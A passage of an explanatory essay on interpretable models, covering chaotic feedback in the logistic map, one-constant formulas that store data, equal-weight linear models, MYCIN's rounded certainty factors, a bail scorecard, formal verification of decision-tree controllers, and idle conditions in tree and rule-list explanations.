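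A person's starting risk depends partly on the model's constant, which belongs to no input and may well be skipped by readers. In the earlier hypothetical default model, z = −2 + 3 × utilization − 0.02 × months employed. For an applicant ten months into a job, an increase in utilization from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the probability of default from 21 to 55 percent. If the constant were −5 and the coefficient on utilization were still 3, the same increase would raise the probability from 1.3 to 5.7 percent.

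The sign of the coefficient is safer to read than its size. In both versions, higher utilization raises every applicant's risk. Dervovic and colleagues suggest replacing the S-shaped function with the straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, that lies closest to the original curve. The coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to everyone's risk, as long as the total stays below 1. The two people in the example end up at 0.41 and 0.56, so their classifications don't change. On public credit and bankruptcy data, this change reduced the accuracy of the risk rankings a little and the accuracy of the probabilities slightly more.

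### Feedback

A lender normally uses a scorecard once per application. Other models run in a loop, where each output affects the next input, so small differences can build up. The standard example is the logistic map, which the ecologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as a model of animal populations. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible population, next year's share is r × x × (1 − x), where r is the rate of growth.

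This table follows a population that starts at 0.4.

| Year | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 | r = 3.9 | r = 3.901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

With r at 2.8, the population settles at about 0.64. At 3.2, it ends up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80. At 3.9, it never settles or repeats, and a change of 0.001 in r determines whether the habitat is nearly full or nearly empty by year 15. The population first becomes chaotic at about 3.57, but as r rises further it returns to a regular cycle of three values near 3.83, in a range that *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content* (2026) calls the period-three window.

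The logistic map meets Lipton's standard of decomposability because its only parameter has a plain meaning as a growth rate. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) uses the map to show that even experts can find a model's behavior very hard to predict, however easy its parameters are to interpret. Someone can run a one-parameter model at every setting and chart the results, but when two or more parameters interact, even summarizing the behavior becomes difficult.

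Feedback magnifies small differences only in some cases. Raising r from 2.8 to 2.81 moves the resting population only from 0.643 to 0.644. The same formula is very stable in one range of r and very unstable in another, and a reader can't tell which range it is in without knowing r. Of the readable models described so far, only the CartPole program runs in a loop, with each push changing the position and speed that determine the next push. A good controller should behave like the map at 2.8. Whether a particular controller does can be tested by varying its numbers and measuring what happens.

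### One constant that fits any data

The extreme case is a formula that can reproduce any dataset with a single adjustable number. Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published one in 2018 and used it to draw an elephant, as Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) reported. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains a formula of this kind step by step:

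f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list, counting from zero, and τ is the number of binary digits of accuracy the user wants for each point. Only α is fitted to the data.

The decimal number 0.278145 can store the values 0.27, 0.81 and 0.45 as consecutive pairs of digits. Multiplying it by 100^x and dropping everything before the decimal point recovers the value at position x. Position 0 gives 0.278145, position 1 gives 0.8145 and position 2 gives 0.45, each within 0.01 of the right value. Boué does the same in binary, where doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left. The data are stored in the digits of the angle arcsin √α, measured in full turns. Multiplying the angle by 2^(xτ) moves the digits for position x to just after the binary point, and the whole turns drop out because the sine repeats after each one. Boué transforms the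 data before storing them so that the squared sine gives back the original values.

The formula is a rewritten form of the logistic map. When r is 4 and x is sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle. Digits far down in the starting value eventually determine the output, and this sensitivity makes the map both hard to predict and useful for storage.

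With suitable values of α, Boué's formula reproduces animal shapes, a recording of a man saying "Hello world", and small color pictures of 3,072 numbers each. The formula learns nothing from these data. When Boué fitted it to 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index, using a constant of about 230 digits, its predictions from the 96th day onward were random.

A model is usually considered comprehensible when it has few parameters, and by that criterion this formula should be about as comprehensible as a model can be. Learning theorists already knew that counting parameters is not enough. They use *capacity* as a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit, and *Predictability, complexity and learning* notes that capacity can be infinite even when the number of parameters is finite.

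The obvious objection is that nobody uses constants like this. Storing 1,000 points at eight binary digits each takes a constant of about 2,400 decimal digits. An ordinary computer number holds about 16, enough for six such points. *spfit*, a software package based on Boué's method, fits a historical record of carbon dioxide levels with a constant of nearly 1,700 digits. Mother Jones called Piantadosi's equation "more a novelty than anything else". Anyone who found a 2,400-digit constant in a credit model would know something was wrong.

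This reply to the one-constant formula is correct. A scorecard or regression with two- or three-digit numbers has too few digits to store a dataset. Boué suggests judging a model by the length of its full description, including digits, and by that measure the formula is no simpler than the data it stores. A reader who counts digits as well as parameters can therefore set an upper limit on how much information the numbers could contain.

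The objection doesn't apply to the other examples, because none of them needs unusual precision. Growth rates written with two digits are enough to make the logistic map settle, alternate or become chaotic. On the credit scorecard, a one-digit threshold selects one of seven rules, which is less than three bits of information. A patient reader can therefore list all seven rules and compare them. But the rules at the two ends of the list differ greatly, since a threshold of 1 flags seven of the eight kinds of applicant and a threshold of 9 flags one.

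## The case that exact numbers seldom matter

Psychologists were arguing about the numbers in simple models long before machine learning, and many concluded that the exact values hardly matter. They held that if a model has the right inputs and the right sign on each weight, one can round the weights, make them all equal in size or even draw their sizes at random, and the predictions will be only slightly less accurate.

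### Equal weights

The argument grew out of a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas and found the formulas better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how good the formula has to be. Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights come from fitting the outcome as closely as possible, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a random draw.

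One test predicted the ratings, from 1 to 5, that faculty had given 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The inputs were an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions using regression weights, checked on students not used to fit them, correlated 0.38 with the ratings. Predictions using equal weights correlated 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgments, which were comparable for only 23 of the students, correlated 0.19.

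Equal weights make sense only when the inputs are on a common scale, usually after subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Exam scores ran from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so a raw sum would have depended almost entirely on the exam score.

Dawes reports correlations for five comparisons. For the models with random weights, Dawes and a colleague fixed the sign of each weight in advance, drew its size at random, and averaged the results of 10,000 models.

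| What the model predicts | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades at Illinois (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades at Illinois (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
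| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also beat regression on both sets of students, but clearly lost to it on the psychiatric patients. Sample size probably explains much of this difference. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before its weights do better than equal ones on new data. The Illinois data had 90 students for ten inputs, or nine per input, while the psychiatric data had 861 patients for eleven inputs, or about 78 per input.

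The ellipses come from an experiment in which the true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and grayness. Every term is a product, so a plain sum has the wrong structure, but it still correlated 0.97 with the true value. Dawes thinks sums work this well whenever more of each input means more of the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. People are good at finding such inputs but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did.

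Even when a model gives its inputs equal weight, the choice of inputs in effect determines how much each consideration counts. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil-liberties groups objected. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. They weighted the three ratings equally because the policymakers could not agree on any other weights, and the city adopted the bullet that scored best. But the two risk ratings were almost perfectly correlated, so harm counted about twice as much as stopping power.

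### Why the weights matter so little

Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" for the fact that weights near the best ones give almost the same output. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows why. Suppose a standardized input x has a best weight of β, but someone uses the weight a instead. This adds an error of (β − a)x to the prediction. Since x has a variance of 1, the explained variance falls by (β − a)². With a best weight of 0.9, the model explains 81 percent of the variance. Any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 explains at least 80 percent, because changing the weight by 0.1 reduces the explained variance by 0.1², or 0.01.

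When the inputs are uncorrelated, the total loss is the sum of these losses. Wainer supposes that the best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75 and that someone replaces them all with 0.5. He calculates an average loss of 1/96 of the variance per input, but he leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. The correct figure is 1/48, or about 2 percent. With three such inputs, the best weights would explain about 81 percent of the variance and equal weights 75 percent. That is still a small loss, though perhaps not the "almost no loss" that Wainer claims.

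The assumption about the range matters more than the slip, because it rules out models that keep two inputs when one is twenty times as important as the other. Wainer calls the assumption "no real restriction", arguing that one should drop inputs with very small weights anyway.

Equal weights can also predict new data better than fitted ones, because fitting picks up accidents of the sample. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that this can happen when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them. They add that this literature does not show that linear models generally do better in new settings.

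### How closely two scores agree

Often the question is how far a simplified score departs from the original, whatever the truth may be. Lumadjeng and colleagues give a formula for this. Let w be the list of original weights, d the list of replacements (for equal weights, just the signs, +1 or −1), and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The correlation between the two scores is

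ρ = wᵀΣd / √(wᵀΣw × dᵀΣd)

If two uncorrelated standardized inputs have weights 2 and 1, and both weights are replaced by 1, the numerator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The two terms under the root are 2² + 1² = 5 and 1² + 1² = 2, so ρ = 3/√(5 × 2) = 3/√10, or about 0.95.

Two scores with a correlation ρ of 0.95 can still rank a fair number of people differently. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the inputs follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the bell curve, then τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. For ρ = 0.95, τ is about 0.80, which means the two scores disagree about the order of roughly one pair of people in ten.

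| Original weights | Replacement | Correlation between inputs | ρ | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 2, 1 | 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 17% |
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 20, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 23% |
| 2, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0.32 | 40% |

The wrong sign in the last row does far more damage than any of the wrong sizes, which is the best argument for reading directions before sizes.

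Positive correlation between inputs helps because the inputs partly repeat each other, so it matters less which of them gets the weight. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a lower limit on the correlation between a weighted score and the equal-weight score when no weight is negative. The limit is the smallest of the inputs' average correlations with all the inputs, where each average includes the input's correlation of 1 with itself. With ten inputs that all correlate 0.8 with one another, the limit is 0.82, even if one input gets all the weight. Negative correlation has the opposite effect, and Dawes and Wainer make an exception for it.

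The formula also shows how much rounding changed the credit scorecard, whose points of 5, 3 and 1 came from exponents of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. If the three inputs (on a logarithmic scale) are uncorrelated and vary equally, a score with weights of 5, 3 and 1 has a correlation of 0.997 with the original and reverses the order of about one pair in forty. Giving all three the same weight lowers the correlation to 0.91 and reverses about one pair in seven. Rounding the weights does almost no harm here, though this calculation doesn't cover the separate step of turning utilization into "high" or "not high".

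### Coarser numbers in MYCIN and in bail decisions

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules, and most had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measured how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X), so 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.7.

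Experts had supplied most of these certainty factors by judgment, and the team wondered how much the numbers mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes a test that Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper ran on ten meningitis cases in 1979. They rounded every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five steps, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

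| Steps between 0 and 1 | Same organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, same treatment | Different organisms, different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Even with every certainty factor in MYCIN rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. This is partly because one antibiotic covers many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right drug. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to accumulate.

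Ten cases is a small test, and Clancey and Cooper did not vary MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2. The program treated any conclusion with a certainty at or below that number as unknown. It would therefore ignore a conclusion supported by two rules with factors of 0.10, which combine to 0.19, but act on it if both factors were 0.11, which combine to 0.21. Clancey had warned colleagues about this in 1976, when the physician writing the meningitis rules was using factors such as 0.05 and 0.15. Clancey had also found that, above 0.2, changing a factor by 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded. The 1979 test included the meningitis rules, and the treatments still mostly stayed the same.

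Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) used much more data in a more recent study, *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*. They built scorecards by selecting a few inputs, fitting a logistic regression, and rounding the coefficients to whole numbers between −3 and 3. On 21 public datasets, scorecards with up to five inputs had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regression with all the inputs did about as well, and random forests reached 0.92. Rounding the coefficients lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

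Jung and colleagues explain this by treating simplification as random noise added to the original score. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the score within each class, then

new AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old AUC) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Noise with half the variance of the score (γ = 0.5) lowers an AUC of 0.90 to 0.85. In the 21 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would lower it to 0.88.

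They also used 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American city to make a rule for deciding which defendants to release without bail before trial. They chose its two inputs with experts from the prosecutor's office.

| Age | Points | Missed court dates in the past | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

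Releasing everyone who scores below 3.5 would free 79 percent of defendants, compared with the 69 percent whom judges actually released. Jung and colleagues estimate that 13.0 percent would miss a court date, compared with 13.3 percent under the judges' decisions. They had to estimate because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Adjusting for information that judges might have had but the records lacked usually changed the estimates by a percentage point or less. Random forests with 64 inputs did no better than this table.

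### Taking a formula apart

These studies simplify several things at once. Lumadjeng and colleagues remove one ingredient at a time, which makes theirs the most useful test of the claim. They start from a fitted formula of the kind behind the credit scorecard. On a logarithmic scale, this formula is a weighted sum with the exponents as weights. They first drop the inputs with the smallest exponents, then derive three simpler models from the pruned formula. The "directional rule" replaces every exponent with +1 or −1 but keeps the continuous inputs. The scorecard and the tally use yes-or-no conditions instead.

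They measure accuracy by PR-AUC, which suits rare events such as fraud. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the model flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of real cases in the data.

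| Dataset | Random ranking | Full formula | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (loan default) | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudecom (online fraud) | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Default (credit-card default) | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| Creditcard (card fraud) | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

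Dropping minor inputs barely hurt performance, even on Loan, where only about six of 42 were kept. The choice of inputs also seems fairly reliable, since a different method, which forces small exponents to zero during training, picked the same inputs on three datasets and nearly the same ones on Default.

Dropping magnitudes did not reduce accuracy on Default, where Lumadjeng and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many inputs. On Loan, accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.642. In one of the fits to Loan, the exponent was 1.92 for interest received and 0.12 for outstanding principal, a sixteenfold difference, but the directional rule gave the two inputs equal weight. Correlation between inputs probably made the loss of accuracy worse. High interest received and low total payments both count as signs of default in the formula, but they are negatively correlated because borrowers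 who have paid more interest have usually paid more in total. Negative correlation of this kind is the exception that Dawes and Wainer allow.

Lumadjeng and colleagues could predict most of this damage from the exponents and the training data, without testing the directional rule. On Loan, Default and Creditcard, the τ they calculated from ρ was off by 0.017 on average, but on Fraudecom it was off by 0.236. Fraudecom's main inputs are small counts, such as how many accounts share an internet address, so many customers tie and τ can't be calculated accurately from ρ. In one fit, ρ was 0.973 but the measured τ was only 0.440.

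The large losses came from replacing continuous values with yes-or-no conditions. On Loan the scorecard reached only 0.329, and on Creditcard it was almost useless. Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that the Creditcard inputs are anonymized mixtures of the original variables, which are poorly suited to cutoffs. But the choice of cutoff also matters. With cutoffs at the median, each condition holds for about half of all transactions, and three such conditions, if independent, all hold for about an eighth. Only 0.17 percent of transactions are fraudulent, so even if every fraud fell within that eighth, less than 1.4 percent of the flagged transactions would be fraudulent. A cutoff that picked out the most extreme 1 percent might do far better. Lumadjeng and colleagues say that their results don't show the best a scorecard could do.

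On this evidence, the weights were often dispensable, unlike the thresholds. On Default, the tally, which ignores the weights, even beat the scorecard, which keeps approximate versions of them.

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the Loan and Fraudecom versions to 36 people and analyzed the answers of 34. Between 92 and 100 percent of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, and people found all the simplified versions easier than the pruned formula. The 14 respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule 57 percent of the time, while the 20 machine-learning researchers chose the scorecard or tally 72 percent of the time. The respondents did not see the accuracy figures, and their stated preferences may not match what they would use at work.

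The directional rule that the finance people liked was presented as a sentence without numbers, which predicts fraud when certain inputs are "high" and others are "low". A reader can tell from the sentence which direction of each input points to fraud, but can't work out any decision, because it gives no cutoffs for "high" and "low" and no way to handle cases where only some of the conditions hold. The version that scored 0.639 was a calculation on exact values.

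### Rankings and individual decisions

Critics objected in the 1970s that correlations don't reflect how serious different mistakes are, such as rejecting a good student or admitting a weak one. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A department with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it only needs a good ranking.

That answers the objection for the department, but not for the applicants. Suppose the department admits the top 10 percent and can use either of two scores, which follow a bell curve and correlate 0.95. About one place in five goes to a different person depending on which score it uses. Both groups of students may do equally well, which is all the flat maximum implies. On Default, the directional rule was as accurate as the full formula, but the τ between them was 0.744, so they ranked about one pair of borrowers in eight differently. Researchers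 call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. Jung and colleagues found that the probabilities from their five-input rules differed from those of a full regression by about 6 percentage points on average.

Bail decisions need a threshold as well as a ranking, because the number of defendants to be released isn't fixed in advance. With the threshold at 3.5, an 18-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 3 and is released. Lowering it to 2.5 would require bail for every defendant aged 18 to 20. The boundaries between age bands can also change the decision. A 30-year-old who has missed one court date scores 4 and needs bail, but at 31 the same person would score 3 and be released.

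## The case for computing with readable models instead of reading them

The bail rule of Jung and colleagues sorts defendants into four age bands and three kinds of court record, which makes twelve kinds of defendant. Adding up the points for all twelve takes a couple of minutes. With the threshold at 3.5, seven kinds go free and five need bail. The list also shows that nobody aged 51 or over needs bail, however many court dates they have missed, because they can't score more than 3. This follows from the printed table, but a reader could easily miss it even after several readings.

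Some computer scientists think the best reason to want short, structured models is that a computer can answer questions about them exactly. They think it matters less whether a person can understand the models by reading them.

### Listing, searching and bounding

Listing every case works for any scorecard, but each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the list. The credit scorecard's three conditions make eight cases, 20 conditions would make about a million, and 50 would make about 10^15. Because a scorecard only adds points, a single sum can often replace the list. For example, one sum was enough to show that nobody reaches 6 without high utilization.

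A decision tree with numerical inputs has too many possible cases to list, because an input such as income can take almost any value. But the tree has only one output for each leaf, the endpoint of a branch, and each leaf covers a "box" made up of one range for each input. The five boxes below describe an invented tree for small loans.

| Box | Income | Loan | Years in current job | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
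| A | up to 40,000 | up to 10,000 | any | approve |
| B | up to 40,000 | over 10,000 | any | refuse |
| C | over 40,000 | any | over 2 | approve |
| D | over 40,000 | up to 8,000 | up to 2 | approve |
| E | over 40,000 | over 8,000 | up to 2 | refuse |

The lender can refuse someone because their income has risen, with the loan and the job unchanged, only if that person is in an approving box before the raise and a refusing box after it. With three approving boxes and two refusing ones, there are six pairs to check. Incomes in C and D are already above 40,000, so a raise can't move anyone from either box to B. A raise also can't move anyone from C to E, which require different lengths of employment, or from D to E or A to B, which require different loans.

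That leaves A and E, which overlap for loans between 8,000 and 10,000 and people with up to two years in the job. Someone who earns 39,000, started work a year ago and wants to borrow 9,000 gets the loan, but would be refused it after a raise to 41,000.

Testing the tree on past applicants might have missed this fault, but the six comparisons cover every possible applicant. They also show exactly whom the fault affects. If the lender increases the 8,000 cutoff to 10,000, A and E no longer overlap, and the same comparisons prove that no one can lose a loan by getting a pay raise. So the tree has the fault only if the loan cutoff for higher earners is below the one for lower earners, which neither a person nor a computer could tell without the numbers.

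For formulas, this is usually done with interval arithmetic, which calculates limits on the result from the lowest and highest values of the inputs. The one-line CartPole program pushes the cart left if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity is above zero, and right otherwise. Suppose the pole leans to the right by at least 0.1 radians and the other three quantities all lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The sum is largest when the angle is exactly 0.1 and the others are −0.05, which gives −0.16 + 0.0155 + 0.105 − 0.66 + 0.115, or about −0.58. Since even the largest sum is below zero, the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole, in all these situations.

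The limit is exact here because each input appears only once. In the logistic map, r × x × (1 − x), the input x appears twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent. With r at 2.8 and x anywhere from 0 to 1, it gives an upper limit of 2.8, although the true maximum is 0.7. Cutting the range of x into ten equal pieces and bounding each one lowers the limit to 0.84. These limits can be too wide but never too narrow, so limits within the safe range prove that the output stays there, while limits outside it may be a false alarm.

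### A tree that plays Pong

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose decision trees because they wanted to prove that software for controlling things like robots is safe, and such proofs are very hard to get for neural networks. Their method, VIPER, trains a neural network on a task and then grows a tree that imitates it. The tree attempts the task, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the tree encounters, and VIPER grows a new tree from the collected examples. VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.

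One test of VIPER used a simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player slides a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge to keep the ball from getting past. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 leaves) that played perfectly in test games.

Bastani and colleagues then used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions described the tree, the motion of the ball, and a ball that starts in the top half of the screen and doesn't return there within 40 steps. Z3 found a case that met them all. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

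Fifteen questions are few enough to read, but this fault comes from the way the tree's moves and the ball's path combine over many steps. After Z3 produced a losing game, Bastani and colleagues could see where the tree made a clearly bad move, and they added a question at the top of the tree to override it. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the fault. Z3 proved that the player never loses with either repair, and each check took about five seconds. The computer found the fault, but people could repair the tree only because they could read and edit it. The original neural network did not lose that game, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose others.

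VIPER's tree for the real Atari version of Pong had 769 nodes. A computer can always list the conditions behind a move in a tree like this, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't do the computation themselves when VIPER's trees are deep. Bastani and colleagues used a computer to measure how far the inputs could shift in a given situation without changing the tree's move, which took under three seconds per situation. A similar measurement on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

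### Longer proofs

Bastani and colleagues also proved that one of their trees keeps the pole up in CartPole, but only for the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of proof to up to 200 steps. They start with one box that contains every possible starting situation. They cut it along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece leads to a single action, and use interval arithmetic to move each piece forward one step. They then repeat the process, checking whether any piece reaches a point where the pole has tipped by more than 12 degrees or the cart has left its permitted area.

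Attempts to prove 21 CartPole trees trained with VIPER safe for 200 steps all failed. Twenty of the trees failed from at least one of 100 million sampled starting states. One tree with a near-perfect average score failed from only 12 of those states, so a test of 1,000 games would have had about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure. The same tree was proved safe for ten steps.

König and colleagues also use failed proofs to improve trees, by tracing each failure back to the situations that led to it and training the tree further from there. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, this produced a tree with a complete 200-step proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the same procedure without the traced failures. In CartPole, training from the traced failures raised the average number of proven steps from 64 to at least 93, but the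 average score fell from 496 to 423, and no tree had a complete proof.

### Conditions that play no part

The same kind of search can find the reasons for a single decision. In research on formal explanations, a reason is a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any input would lose the guarantee.

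An applicant who meets all three conditions on the credit scorecard scores 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. High utilization and short employment guarantee the flag, since they add up to 8 and the threshold is 6. High utilization and low age also guarantee it, since they add up to exactly 6. The flag therefore has two separate reasons, and neither includes all three conditions. If the lender lowered the threshold to 5, high utilization would be the only reason.

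A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. With the threshold at 6, this applicant could avoid the flag by lowering utilization. Staying in the job longer and getting older would also avoid it, but only if both happened.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that many paths through decision trees contain conditions that play no part in the decision, though people usually assume that the path a case took is the reason for its outcome. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and owns a home, or who has a guarantor and savings. Written as a tree, this policy has seven paths.

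| Job? | Owns home? | Guarantor? | Savings? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | | | approve |
| yes | no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | no | | refuse |
| no | | yes | yes | approve |
| no | | yes | no | refuse |
| no | | no | | refuse |

For an applicant on the second path, the guarantor and the savings were enough. Every path to refusal has a "no" for one or the other, so the lender can't refuse anyone who has both. The applicant might wrongly conclude that having a job helped, or even that not owning a home did.

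Published trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues examine a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, made by software that looks for the best small tree, and find a path with five conditions where two would be enough. In a tree that predicts reoffending, one path covers people aged 25 or younger who have two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes. The tree predicts that they will reoffend, and it would predict the same whatever their juvenile record. A defendant who read the path would see a clean juvenile record listed as if it were a reason for the prediction.

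A computer can easily remove these idle conditions. It takes out one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with a different verdict, using the same comparison of boxes as in the income example. Izza and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. They also prove that a better tree won't always avoid idle conditions, because for some functions even the smallest possible tree has paths with far more conditions than the reason needs.

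The path is still an accurate record of how the tree reached its decision, and an auditor needs nothing more to replay it. But an applicant can't tell from the path alone what mattered to the decision.

### Rule lists and rule sets

Rule lists can mislead applicants in a similar way. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with neither a job nor savings, otherwise approves anyone with a guarantor, and refuses everyone else. An applicant with none of the three is refused under the first rule, and may wrongly conclude that finding a job would get them approved. Approval requires both a guarantor and either a job or savings.

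This example is adapted from *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021), which proves that long lists are, in a technical sense, hard to explain. A rule takes effect only if all the earlier rules fail, so finding out whether a list can ever produce a certain verdict may require finding an input for which many rules fail at once. This is as hard as satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem. The paper also shows that no method can find an irreducible reason in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Rewriting the list as a tree makes reasons easy to find, but the tree may be enormously larger than the list.

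In practice, computers can find the reasons for a rule list's decisions even when the list is long. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained lists on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules in each list. A laptop found every irreducible reason for every case within a limit of half an hour per list. On some datasets the reasons averaged up to about 16 inputs each, which is a lot to read. The study left out the very short lists produced by methods such as Angelino and colleagues'. The hardness result concerns the worst case as lists grow, and a list of four rules is fairly easy for both a computer and a careful person.

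Some methods learn an unordered set of rules instead. Two rules may apply to the same case and give different verdicts, so the software needs a way to resolve the conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) examines how often this can happen in models from widely used software. In rule sets from the Orange package, about half of the pairs of rules with different verdicts could both apply to the same case. In Boomer, which combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy, the figure was 99 percent.

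A tree can't have such conflicts, because each case follows only one path, but it can have idle conditions. A condition is idle if it can be deleted from a path because other paths with the same verdict already cover the extra cases. Siala and colleagues grew 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and found idle conditions in 175 of them. The check ran out of time on the other 21. In the affected trees, about a third of the conditions were idle. Software that searches for an optimal tree produced fewer idle conditions. They appeared in 135 of 177 trees and made up an average of 10 percent of the conditions in those trees.

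They also identify when reading is enough. If no rules conflict and no condition is idle, a person can read an irreducible reason directly from the conditions of the rule that applies, at least when each condition requires an input to have one particular value. A computer can check for conflicts and idle conditions in advance, so a lender could fix them before showing its rules to anyone.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

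Courts have also considered whether a formula explains a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should get the formula, her own value for each factor, and the exact intervals, bounded by thresholds, within which different data count as the same.

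The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result.

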